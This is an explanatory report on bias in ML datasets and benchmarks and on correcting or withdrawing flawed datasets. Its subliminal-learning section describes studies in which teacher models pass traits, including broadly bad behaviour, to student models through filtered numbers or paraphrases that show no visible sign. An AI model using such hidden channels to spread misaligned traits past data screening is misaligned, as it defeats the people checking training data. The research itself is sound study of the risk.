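| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on data containing 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before correction, but less toxic after every kind of correction. Steering worked best at 10% and less well at higher percentages. The researchers attribute this to how models represent toxicity. With few toxic examples in training, the representation is poor and overlaps with other concepts, so a correction misses part of the toxicity and interferes with other abilities. Consistent with this, they found that simple classifiers could detect toxic text more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 4chan posts than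 from that of a model trained without them.

Strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, and the effect was larger for the one trained on 4chan posts. Weak steering hardly worsened their predictions.

This result is a good reason not to assume that the cleanest pretraining data always produces the best-behaved model. It is a much weaker reason to leave offensive items in a benchmark, because the benefit appears only if someone corrects the model afterwards, and benchmark creators cannot ensure that their users will. The experiment also measured toxic language, not stereotyped associations, and tested only small models.

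Neither experiment provides much evidence about the doses that remain after careful screening. Lantern's estimated 830 unwanted captions are about 0.17% of its 500,000, and the lowest nonzero dose in both experiments was about 30 times higher. Such a small residue may have a negligible effect, or its effect may be concentrated on a few groups. To find out, researchers would have to train models on the same dataset with and without its last few hundred unwanted items and test them on the groups concerned.

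### Traits that pass without visible signs

All the methods discussed so far assume that someone could find the bias in the data by reading or counting. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that breaks this assumption, which they called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the main experiment. Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

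A preference for owls is harmless, but Cloud and colleagues also trained a teacher model to behave badly in a wide range of situations. Its students picked up the bad behaviour from numbers alone, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

In March 2026, Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences can carry a trait in the same way. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words connected with the animal. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these paraphrases and another on paraphrases from a model with no favourite animal. For dolphins and eagles, they repeated the experiment with sentences that insulted the animal, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies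 who terrorize other sea-creatures."

| Teacher's favourite animal | Increase with unrelated sentences | Increase with insulting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points | 12.8 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 points | Not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 points | Not tested |

Each increase is a difference between the two students, so the paraphrasing itself cannot explain it. The preferences for dolphins and eagles transferred about equally well through text that said the opposite. However, no person checked the paraphrases systematically, so the automatic checks may have missed slight shifts in meaning.

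If this happens with social prejudices too, screening the items is not enough, because a prejudiced model could write polite, accurate and well-balanced questions and still pass on its prejudice to models trained on them. Creators would also have to examine the model that writes the items, for example by asking it to write freely about people from different groups and counting the associations in its answers.

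Two papers from June 2026 suggest that the risk is narrower. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune models cheaply. LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α / r) × BA

W₀ is a table of original weights, and B and A are two narrow tables that training fills in. α sets the strength of the addition, and the rank, r, is the width of B and the height of A. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

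The researchers fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, at many ranks. Where a preference passed to the student, it was weak at very low and at high ranks, and strongest in between. The effect peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning.

The inherited bias also depended on the instructions the student model received. At rank 32, a student of a teacher model biased toward wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as the training examples. Without that instruction, the figure was 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%.

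Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found that full fine-tuning did not pass on preferences in any of three open models. They offer an explanation for how preferences are passed on in other cases. Telling a model to love cats shifts its internal activity in a fairly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that starts from the same model can imitate those numbers by learning the same shift, and it acquires the love of cats as a result. When the researchers undid the student's shift in this direction, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared.

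This would explain why the effect mostly occurs between copies of the same model, since another model represents cats and numbers differently. It would also explain why some traits do not transfer at all. If an instruction does not clearly shift the teacher, the student has nothing useful to imitate.

The effect could still do harm even if it is an artefact of LoRA, because many developers use LoRA. It is also unclear whether the LoRA explanation covers the paraphrase experiment. OpenAI does not reveal how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could study only open models. The original experiments have also become harder to repeat. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports that OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for the models that Cloud and colleagues used.

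Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the effect in September 2026 with open models and LoRA, and found it very uneven. Students picked up preferences for politicians more strongly than preferences for animals. One Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers. Some students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal, and a third model, Ministral, showed almost no effect. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to distinguish number sequences written by a teacher that preferred pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, against 0.50 for guessing, so such a filter would have been practically useless.

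Rewriting the data does not reliably help either. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five open models on solutions to mathematics problems written by teacher models with a preference for animals. In many cases, the student models still acquired the preference when the problems were paraphrased. Penalising the student during training for moving away from the original model, most heavily at the start, worked better. This reduced the average increase in the preference from 3.3 to 0.9 percentage points, while the average gain in mathematics fell only from 23.0 to 22.2 points. The effect on mathematics varied between models, and one of the five lost about seven points of its gain.

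Only someone who trains a model can apply this remedy, but dataset creators can help by naming the exact model that wrote their items and publishing the instructions they gave it, including any assigned role or opinion. Users can then avoid fine-tuning the same model with LoRA, the riskiest combination in the open-model experiments, or at least compare the model's behaviour before and after training.

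None of these experiments tested whether a model can pick up a stereotype about a social group from data that shows no sign of it. Until one does, most creators should probably worry more about the associations they can count than about hidden ones. The visibly biased biographies changed how a model treated men and women at every dose tested.

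## What benchmark scores inherit

Residual bias in a dataset affects benchmark scores even when the dataset is used only for testing. Companies use these scores to decide which version of a model to release, and researchers use them to decide which methods to pursue. If a model can answer some items correctly by relying on a stereotype, or if few items mention a particular group, the highest-scoring model may not be the best one.

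### Items that a stereotype can answer

A model might be asked who left the message in the sentence "The plumber called the secretary back because she had left a message". The answer is the secretary, because people call back someone who has tried to reach them. A model that interprets the sentence correctly will get this right, but so will one that only associates secretaries with women. If "she" is changed to "he", the answer is still the secretary, but that association now leads to the wrong answer, the plumber.

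Models seem to fall back on stereotypes. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) reports that adding mistakes typical of language learners to WinoBias sentences lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 5.8 points when the correct answer fit the stereotype, but by 8.7 to 11.3 points when it contradicted the stereotype. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, accuracy fell by only 2.9 to 4.6 points. The mistakes probably made the sentences harder to understand, so the models guessed more often and relied on the stereotype when they did.

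*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found a consistent preference for stereotypical answers on WinoBias and on BBQ, a question-answering test for social bias. The preference appeared even when the text made the right answer clear, and it was much stronger when the text did not. In a general benchmark, vaguely worded items are therefore the most likely to give credit for a stereotypical answer.

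### A lead that comes from 30 items

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, and a stereotype is enough to answer 30 of them.

| Items | Model A | Model B | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 suspect items | 28 (93.3%) | 15 (50.0%) | A by 13 |
| 970 other items | 700 (72.2%) | 705 (72.7%) | B by 5 |
| All 1,000 | 728 (72.8%) | 720 (72.0%) | A by 8 |

Model A leads overall, although B does better on the other 970 items. If both are versions of one company's model, the company will probably keep A and build the next version on it, even though nobody trained on the benchmark. Kraft and colleagues argue that popular benchmarks create this kind of incentive, since strong results also bring researchers visibility and credibility.

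Publishing all three rows of the table lets readers see where the lead comes from. The creators should choose the suspect items before they see any model's answers, because otherwise they could pick the items a rival's model did well on. They should also publish the item numbers so that others can repeat the calculation.

A may have scored higher on those 30 items because it relies on stereotypes or because it is more accurate on their subjects, and the table does not show which. The creators can test this by writing a reversed version of each item, like the sentence with "he". If A also gets 28 of the reversed items right, its lead is legitimate, and dropping the 30 items would be unfair. If A gets only 4 right while B still gets 15, A was relying on the stereotype. Giving half a point for each version would then put B ahead by 720 to 716.

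Neither overall lead is large compared with the uncertainty. If the 1,000 items are a random sample of the questions the creators could have asked, the 95% confidence intervals are 70.0% to 75.5% for A's score and 69.1% to 74.7% for B's. Comparing these intervals is a crude test because both models answered the same items. McNemar's test suits such data better because it uses only the items that exactly one model got right.

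This example must have at least 18 such items, with 13 in A's favour and 5 in B's. Even then, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 10% of the time. Real models usually disagree on many more items, which would make an eight-item lead even less convincing. B's five-item lead on the other 970 items cannot reach significance at the 5% level either. The only clear difference is on the 30 suspect items, where chance would produce a gap this wide less than 0.3% of the time.

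A larger benchmark would reduce the random error but not the bias. With 10,000 items in the same proportions, A would lead by 80 items. If the models disagreed on a tenth of the items, that lead would be statistically significant, and researchers would confidently rank A first even though its lead came from the suspect items.

### Skew in 20 question-answering datasets

Kraft and colleagues, whose review of benchmark papers found little disclosure of social bias, also measured how 20 of the datasets represent people and places. They used Wikidata to find each person's gender, occupation and religion, and the location of places and events. Some datasets identify the relevant Wikipedia articles, which lead to the Wikidata entries. For the others, the researchers used an entity linker, a program that finds names in a text and matches them to database entries.

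All the datasets based on Wikipedia mentioned far more men than women. The commonsense tests WinoGrande and HellaSwag were the most balanced. Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 datasets with enough data on religion. Most locations were in North America and Western Europe. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the United States accounted for 56% of the named locations and the United Kingdom for 9%.

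Occupations differed by gender too. In WinoGrande and in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ten most common occupations for men included several kinds of athlete, while those for women leaned towards entertainment. This result is less reliable than the others because GSM8K's problems are mostly about invented people with ordinary first names, and the linker probably matched many of them to famous people with the same names. If so, it recorded the famous people's occupations.

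For CommonsenseQA, the linker found only 28 men and 5 women, so the researchers also searched the questions for gendered words. "He", "man" or "his" appeared in 179 questions, and "she", "woman", "her" or "hers" in 49. One question is about a man working on a sculpture, and another is about a woman who has finished washing clothes. The creators mostly chose men even when gender made no difference to the answer.

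These counts show that the datasets are skewed, but not that the skew affects any model, because Kraft and colleagues did not test models. The skew could still hide a model's weakness. For example, on 228 questions in CommonsenseQA's proportions (179 about men and 49 about women), a model that correctly answers 80% of the questions about men and 70% of those about women would score 77.9%, higher than a model that scores 77% on both. With equal numbers of each, the first model would score 75% and rank below the second.

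### When a group is missing altogether

If a benchmark has no items about a group, nobody can recalculate the score with more weight on that group. But it is possible to work out how different the missing items would have to be to reverse a ranking. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, gives a formula that applies to any score averaged over items:

lead on everything = (1 − W) × lead on included items + W × lead on missing items

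W is the missing share of all the items that the benchmark should cover. Including the missing items would reverse the ranking if the leading model's advantage on them is smaller than its current lead by more than that lead divided by W. If model A leads model B by 0.8 points and 10% of the items are missing, this threshold is 8 points, so B would have to lead by more than 7.2 points on the missing items. Creators can calculate the threshold without writing new items, but they need to test the models on real items to find out whether the difference exceeds it.

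Li tested this on WN18RR, a benchmark in which models predict links between word meanings in WordNet. It includes 41,105 of the 112,199 meanings that Li considered relevant, and the missing ones tend to be rarer. Li trained models on the larger set, then scored them on the benchmark's own test questions with and without the missing meanings among the possible answers. Adding them reversed the order of one of the 15 pairs of models, and on only one of the two measures Li used. Leaving out almost two thirds of the possible answers had little effect on the rankings in this case. Results for rare word meanings are weak evidence about social groups, though, and a model may do much worse on a group that its developers never tested.

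### What changes when researchers change the items

Several studies have rewritten or separated a benchmark's items to see how the scores change. In *Lost in Cultural Translation*, Karim, Karim and colleagues (2025) adapted 1,198 GSM8K problems to six countries, including Haiti, Pakistan and Somalia. They replaced names, foods and other cultural details but kept the numbers and reasoning. A model got credit for a problem only if it answered correctly in all three attempts.

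Accuracy generally fell, by between 0.3 points (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 5.9 points (Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model). The drops were mostly significant under McNemar's test for several models, but generally not for Claude. Mistral Saba, whose training data included text from the Middle East and South Asia, did better than some larger models on the Pakistani version.

The rewriting itself may account for part of the drop. In one problem, boxes of chocolate bars became boxes of sai bhaji, a spinach dish, and the model had to work out "how many Sai bhaji are in a box", a question that people in Pakistan might also find odd.

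In *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free*, Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues (2025) rewrote all 1,319 GSM8K test problems for five regions and found larger differences between models. Averaged over five ways of prompting, Llama 3.1 8B scored 13 points lower on the African version than on the original, while Gemma 3 27B scored slightly higher. The gap between two models' scores can therefore depend heavily on whose daily life the problems describe. However, three Indian computer science students checked all the versions and may have missed mistakes in the Korean or Kenyan details. The much stronger models that have since replaced those in both studies may also be less sensitive to such changes.

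For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had annotators review 2,850 existing MMLU questions, and the annotators judged that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of the questions that depended on geography, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. The researchers ranked 14 models in many languages on the culturally sensitive questions, on the remaining questions, and on both together. Compared with the combined ranking, an average of 5.7 models changed rank on the sensitive questions and 3.4 on the others.

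Culture is only one possible reason for this difference. There were 792 sensitive questions and 2,058 others, so chance affects the ranking on the sensitive questions more. The other questions also make up most of the combined set, so their ranking is bound to resemble the combined one. The subjects also differ, with 56% of the sensitive questions coming from the humanities, compared with 10% of the others. A fairer comparison would match the two sets for size and subject.

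Even changes unrelated to culture can shift scores. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), different ways of selecting items changed a model's accuracy by an average of 3.39 points in English and 4.95 in Korean. Li describes an earlier study of models descended from Llama and from Qwen, two families of open models. The researchers turned a near-tie into a lead of 6 to 11 points for either family by choosing questions with features that favoured it. Anyone who removes suspect items should therefore compare the new ranking with the rankings produced by randomly removing the same number of items, matched for difficulty. If random removals change the ranking just as much, the stereotypes may not have caused the change.

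Singh and colleagues recommend reporting results on culturally sensitive questions separately. *MuBench* (2025), which covers 61 languages, instead deleted every item that GPT-4o labelled as sensitive, although human experts labelled far fewer. Separate scores are usually better because users who disagree with the labels can still include those items in their totals.

### Benchmarks that measure bias

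Flawed items can also distort the results of benchmarks built to measure bias, such as CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. On both, a score of 50% means a model has no overall preference for the stereotyping sentences. In 2021, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues described 22 kinds of flaw in such benchmarks, including unclear stereotypes and sentence pairs that differ in the wrong way.

In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) used that work to repair the gender items in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. One StereoSet item contrasted a young grandfather with an old one, which is a difference in age, not gender. A CrowS-Pairs item contrasted women with house burglars, so a model's choice would be weak evidence of how it treats women compared with men. They deleted or rewrote such items so that each remaining pair differed only in gender, which reduced the total from 462 to 410.

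The two datasets still covered different stereotypes. Items about roles and behaviours, such as who washes the dishes, made up 53.5% of CrowS-Pairs but only 22.0% of StereoSet, which had more items about attitudes and beliefs. One model, ALBERT-large, scored 50.3% on the repaired CrowS-Pairs and 62.2% on the repaired StereoSet. A developer who ran only CrowS-Pairs would have concluded that the model had almost no gender bias.

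Zakizadeh and Pilehvar then compared how the two benchmarks ranked about 20 versions of older language models.

| Version of the datasets | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.33 |
| Repaired | 0.45 |
| Repaired, with equal weight for each type of stereotype | 0.67 |

Agreement improved after reweighting, which suggests that part of the conflict came from the mix of stereotypes. But these correlations are imprecise because there were so few models, many of them variants of one another. Even when the researchers compared only items about roles and behaviours, the correlation was just 0.30, so the mix cannot be the whole explanation.

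Newer tests do not agree any better. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten bias tests on ten recent models, starting with stereotypes about gender and occupations. On BBQ and BiasAsker, most models nearly always gave a neutral answer, so those tests barely distinguished between them. The other eight all detected bias but ranked the models differently. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.07. Random rankings would agree at least that much 83% of the time.

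Each test had only 12 to 40 items, and no single test ranked the models reliably. More items would improve reliability, but probably wouldn't resolve the differences between the tests' rankings. When the researchers added six weaker models that differed more from one another, several tests became more reliable, but their rankings still differed. The tests also differed on the direction of the bias. When models had to choose between equally qualified candidates, they mostly favoured women, but the texts they wrote freely tended to follow male stereotypes. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) also found that widely used methods ranked models differently.

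An overall score can also hide opposite biases within one test. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) used StereoSet to test reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Four of five leading models looked roughly neutral overall, but their results by category showed gender and occupational stereotypes. In a larger group of 16 models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none preferred the opposite. On race, seven preferred the stereotypes and seven preferred the opposite.

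A low score on one bias benchmark is weak evidence that a model is fair, and a score slightly lower than a competitor's is even weaker evidence that it is fairer. An employer choosing between two models to sort job applications would learn more by testing both on realistic applications that differ only in the candidate's demographic group and looking at the results for each group separately.

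## Correcting, restricting and withdrawing a released dataset

Users will probably find unwanted items in a dataset after release, however carefully its creators screened it. When someone reports an item, the creators can delete it and publish a corrected version. If the problem is more serious, they can restrict access to the data or withdraw it. These measures don't change the copies people have already downloaded, and researchers have kept using several faulty datasets for years after their creators corrected or withdrew them.

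### Small corrections

Suppose a user of Lantern, the invented benchmark of news photographs, reports a caption that calls migrants liars. Deleting it lowers the estimated number of unwanted captions only from 830 to 829. The creators can remove more if they also search for similar captions, because the screening that missed this one probably missed others like it.

The creators should then release the corrected files under a new version number, with a change log that lists each deleted or edited item and the reason. Without version numbers, people can unknowingly use different data under the same name. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* describes how this happened with Iris, a small table of flower measurements that researchers often use to test classification methods. Several versions with different measurements for a few flowers circulated for years, so published results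 on Iris are not necessarily comparable.

### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

80 Million Tiny Images was a collection of 79.3 million pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels. Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and Bill Freeman built it by taking more than 53,000 nouns from WordNet and using a program to download pictures for each noun from search engines. Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane audited the collection in 2020. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, nearly 2,000 pictures were labelled with a racial slur, other labels included "rape suspect", and some photographs had been taken up women's skirts without their consent.

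The creators apologised and withdrew the whole collection. In a statement reproduced by The Next Web (2020), they explained that there were too many pictures to inspect and that people would struggle to recognise what such small ones showed. Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled* quotes them as saying, "It has been taken offline and it will not be put back online." They also asked researchers to stop using the data and delete their copies.

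*Automating Ambiguity* (2022) recounts that the auditors had wanted the creators to remove only the offensive categories, as the ImageNet team planned to do. At ten seconds each, one person could read the 53,000 category names in about 150 hours, whereas checking all the pictures would take 220,000 hours. But removing categories would have left in place any degrading photographs filed under ordinary nouns, and reviewers could not have reliably recognised them, so withdrawal was safer for the people in the pictures.

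By the time its creators withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images, other publications had cited the paper introducing the dataset more than 1,700 times, according to *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020). CIFAR-10, a popular benchmark of animals and vehicles, uses some of the same pictures. Researchers still use it, and its creators labelled the pictures separately, so the slurs in the original dataset's labels did not carry over.

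Withdrawal also makes a dataset harder to study. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) argues that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards, because it does little to solve the underlying problems. If a dataset has already shaped systems in everyday use, researchers may need it to understand how those systems behave. If creators can lawfully keep a copy, they can partly meet this need by archiving it and giving access only to people who study the dataset itself.

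### LAION-5B and Re-LAION

LAION-5B links to more than five billion captioned web images but does not contain them. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that 1,008 of the links led to known or likely images of child sexual abuse. LAION (2023), the non-profit that publishes the collection, took its datasets offline on the day of the report.

LAION's filters had missed these links, so it turned to hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from files. Identical files have identical hashes, so two organisations can check whether they have the same image without showing it to each other. The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection keep hashes of known abuse images. LAION had already calculated hashes for its own images in early 2023 to guard against tampering, so it could search for matches without opening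 any links. LAION (2024) reports the following results.

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| David Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, without duplicates | | 2,236 |

LAION removed all 2,236 links. Thiel's short list produced most of the matches because it came from an investigation of this dataset, but the two general lists added another 522 links.

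LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound, because many of the links were probably dead by then. The bound is reasonable for images the three sources had recorded by July 2024. But LAION also uses the figure to dismiss estimates of many thousands. The matching doesn't justify this, because it misses images that nobody has recorded and resized copies of known images, which have different hashes.

In August 2024, LAION released the revised collection, Re-LAION-5B, in two versions. For the first, it also removed about 65 million entries that a classifier had scored as very likely unsafe and whose text contained suspicious keywords. For the second, it lowered the classifier's threshold and removed about 176 million entries. Users of either version must state their affiliation and agree to use the data for research.

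Removing so many entries also kept the change log from exposing the illegal links. A list of only those 2,236 links would have been a directory of abuse material, but in the first version they make up roughly one in 29,000 deletions. People who have an old copy can compare it with Re-LAION and delete whatever Re-LAION lacks, without learning which links were illegal. MONET's creators cleaned their collection this way.

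### The German Credit data

The German Credit data describes 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. Hofmann (1994) donated it to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, and researchers often use it to test whether credit models treat groups fairly. Its documentation gave the wrong meanings for the codes of eight variables. It described renters as owners, owners as people living rent-free, and people living rent-free as renters. It also reversed the code for foreign workers, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers appeared to be German (*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, 2022). Any bias that researchers measured against foreign workers would therefore have been bias against Germans.

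Ulrike Grömping traced the data back to older German publications and donated a corrected version in November 2019. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's page for it, *South German Credit* (2019), warns of "severe errors" in the old coding and explains that nobody can recover the borrowers' sex from the data, because single men share a code with women who are or have been married.

Researchers continued to infer sex from the faulty variable. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) split it into sex and marital status. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) counted 310 women, 35% of whom defaulted, and 690 men, 28% of whom defaulted. Because the 310 "women" include an unknown number of single men, the difference in default rates is not reliable evidence about either sex.

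One likely reason is that the corrected data has a new name and its own page, so people who follow a reference in an older paper arrive at the old version. The repository still offered that version in August 2026, with a few lines of code for loading it.

### Copies and derived datasets

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of faces and people. Two of these, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, had been unavailable from their creators since 2019. MS-Celeb-1M was a Microsoft collection of celebrity photographs. DukeMTMC was footage from eight surveillance cameras on the Duke University campus, and Paullada and colleagues note that researchers had shared it without the consent of the people filmed. The table shows what Peng and colleagues found after the two withdrawals.

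| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | On two file-sharing sites | No copy found |
| Derived datasets still available with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories still offering models trained on it | 20 | None found |
| Uses in 2020, in a sample of a fifth of the papers | 54 | 73 |

Scaling this up to all the papers suggests that about 270 papers used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives in 2020, and about 370 used DukeMTMC or its derivatives. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers knew of no systematic way to find every derivative. Across the three datasets, they found 41 derivatives, including trained models.

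Most people get withdrawn data indirectly. Princeton's centre for technology policy, CITP, reported in 2020 that at least 116 of 135 papers using DukeMTMC data had used a derived dataset. A warning on the original page would have reached few of those researchers, but there was no warning because the page had stopped working. The MS-Celeb-1M page contained only filler text. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", which didn't give people a reason to stop using the data.

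Licences did not help much either. The MS-Celeb-1M licence allowed only non-commercial research, but Peng and colleagues found 21 repositories with models trained on the data, and only 3 of them kept this restriction.

Use of withdrawn data may decline over time. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects that still used MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022. There may have been others, because searches on GitHub itself had found none and the four turned up only through Google.

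A more recent case shows that publishers can intervene by retracting work that used a dataset. In 2019, a retired engineer collected more than 2,900 photographs of children's faces from websites, labelled half of the children as autistic without confirming any diagnosis, and posted the collection on Kaggle, a dataset-sharing site. Kaggle removed it, but the engineer uploaded it to Google Drive, and other users posted what appeared to be copies on Kaggle. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks* found at least 90 publications citing some version of the data. By March 2026, Springer Nature had retracted 38 works that relied on it, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset*. The risk of retraction gives researchers a strong reason to avoid a dataset, even if they might ignore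 a notice on its download page.

### Why a correction does not reach trained models

Deleting a caption from a dataset does not change a model already trained on it, because what the model learned is stored in its weights. The developer would have to retrain the model without the caption or try to correct the model's behaviour in some other way. Anyone who has built on the model would then have to switch to the new version.

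Developers can also stop distributing the model. The Stanford report recommended this, where feasible, for image generators trained on LAION-5B. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) notes that the company Runway had recently removed one of these generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Hugging Face. Copies already downloaded would still work.

Even new models may learn from uncorrected data. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) found that 95.5% of 2,082 officially corrected errors remained in a public dataset of European Union law. Gracia then asked five language models 59 questions whose answers depended on such corrections. More than half of the responses matched neither the corrected nor the uncorrected version. Of the 127 that matched one, 45% matched the uncorrected version.

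When the models saw both versions side by side, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, little better than chance. When a label showed which text was the correction and the date of each version, they chose it 93% of the time. The test was easy because the label practically revealed the answer, but the result suggests that corrections are more useful when they are clearly marked in the data.

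These errors are legal rather than social, and the study has weaknesses. An AI model did almost all of the reading and judging, and Gracia co-founded a company that sells related tools. Gracia also found no sign that a model trained on legal text favored the errors more than its base model did, so the wrong answers may not come from the datasets examined.

### Scores on a changed benchmark

Correcting a benchmark also makes scores on the old and new versions impossible to compare. In the earlier example, a stereotype was enough to answer 30 of the benchmark's 1,000 items. If the creators delete those 30 and someone then tests a new model, C, on the remaining 970, C's score is not comparable with earlier models' scores on all 1,000.

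| | Version 1 (1,000 items) | Version 2 (970 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Model B | 72.0% | 72.7% |
| Model C | Not tested | 72.5% |

A reader who compares C's score with the published scores for version 1 will conclude that C is worse than A and better than B. When all three are scored on the same 970 items, C is better than A and worse than B. B also appears to have improved by 0.7 points, although nobody has changed it.

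If the creators only delete items, they can recalculate old scores from the models' saved answers, which is a good reason to publish answers item by item. If they add or reword items, someone has to rerun the old models, some of which may no longer be available. Creators should therefore collect small corrections and release them together, perhaps once a year, but remove dangerous or illegal material immediately. Researchers should state the dataset version next to every score.

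### Steps for a user

Suppose a company wants to train a tool on Lantern that describes news photographs to blind readers. It can take these steps:

1. **Read the disclosure.** Lantern's creators did not test for links with disability. Some of the company's customers will have other disabilities besides blindness, so this gap matters.
2. **Check the version.** The company should look for a newer release or a withdrawal notice, and search for the dataset's name together with words such as "errors" or "retracted". If the creators publish a hash of each file, comparing it with the hash of the downloaded file will show whether the two are identical. For a derived dataset, the company also has to check the original.
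3. **Sample the part that matters.** If 3,000 captions mention disability, one person can read 600 of them, chosen at random, in under two hours. If none is unwanted, there are probably no more than about 15 among the 3,000, assuming that the reader recognises them all.
4. **Test the finished tool by group.** Because bias can also come from the model the company started with, it should run the tool on comparable photographs of people with and without visible disabilities, and compare the errors and negatively connoted words in its descriptions.
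5. **Report what turns up.** A useful report gives the version, the item number and the reason the item is unwanted. Anyone who finds a suspected image of child abuse should report the link to a hotline such as the Internet Watch Foundation's and never forward the image.

When a finding could help someone cause harm, the dataset's creators should hear about it before the public does. LAION complained that it learned of Thiel's findings from a journalist only a day before publication, though the researchers had known about the problem for weeks or months.

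### What repositories can do

Repositories can reach people whom creators cannot, because users download the data there. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* recommends that repositories assign a new version number whenever a file changes, require a named contact for each dataset and collect users' reports in one place. When creators withdraw a dataset, the repository should keep its page online, with the original description, the reason for the withdrawal and instructions for people who have copies. The Tiny Images page on Papers with Code, a site that linked datasets to research papers, displayed a warning that the dataset "has been retracted and should not be used".

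Some repositories, including Zenodo and Mendeley, consider themselves infrastructure providers and do not review data. But a repository can display a creator's withdrawal notice without judging the content. It could also link each derived dataset to its source, so that a warning about DukeMTMC would also appear on the pages of its derivatives. For datasets that people load with a line of code, such as German Credit, the code could print a warning and the name of the corrected version, so that even people who never visit the dataset's page would see them.
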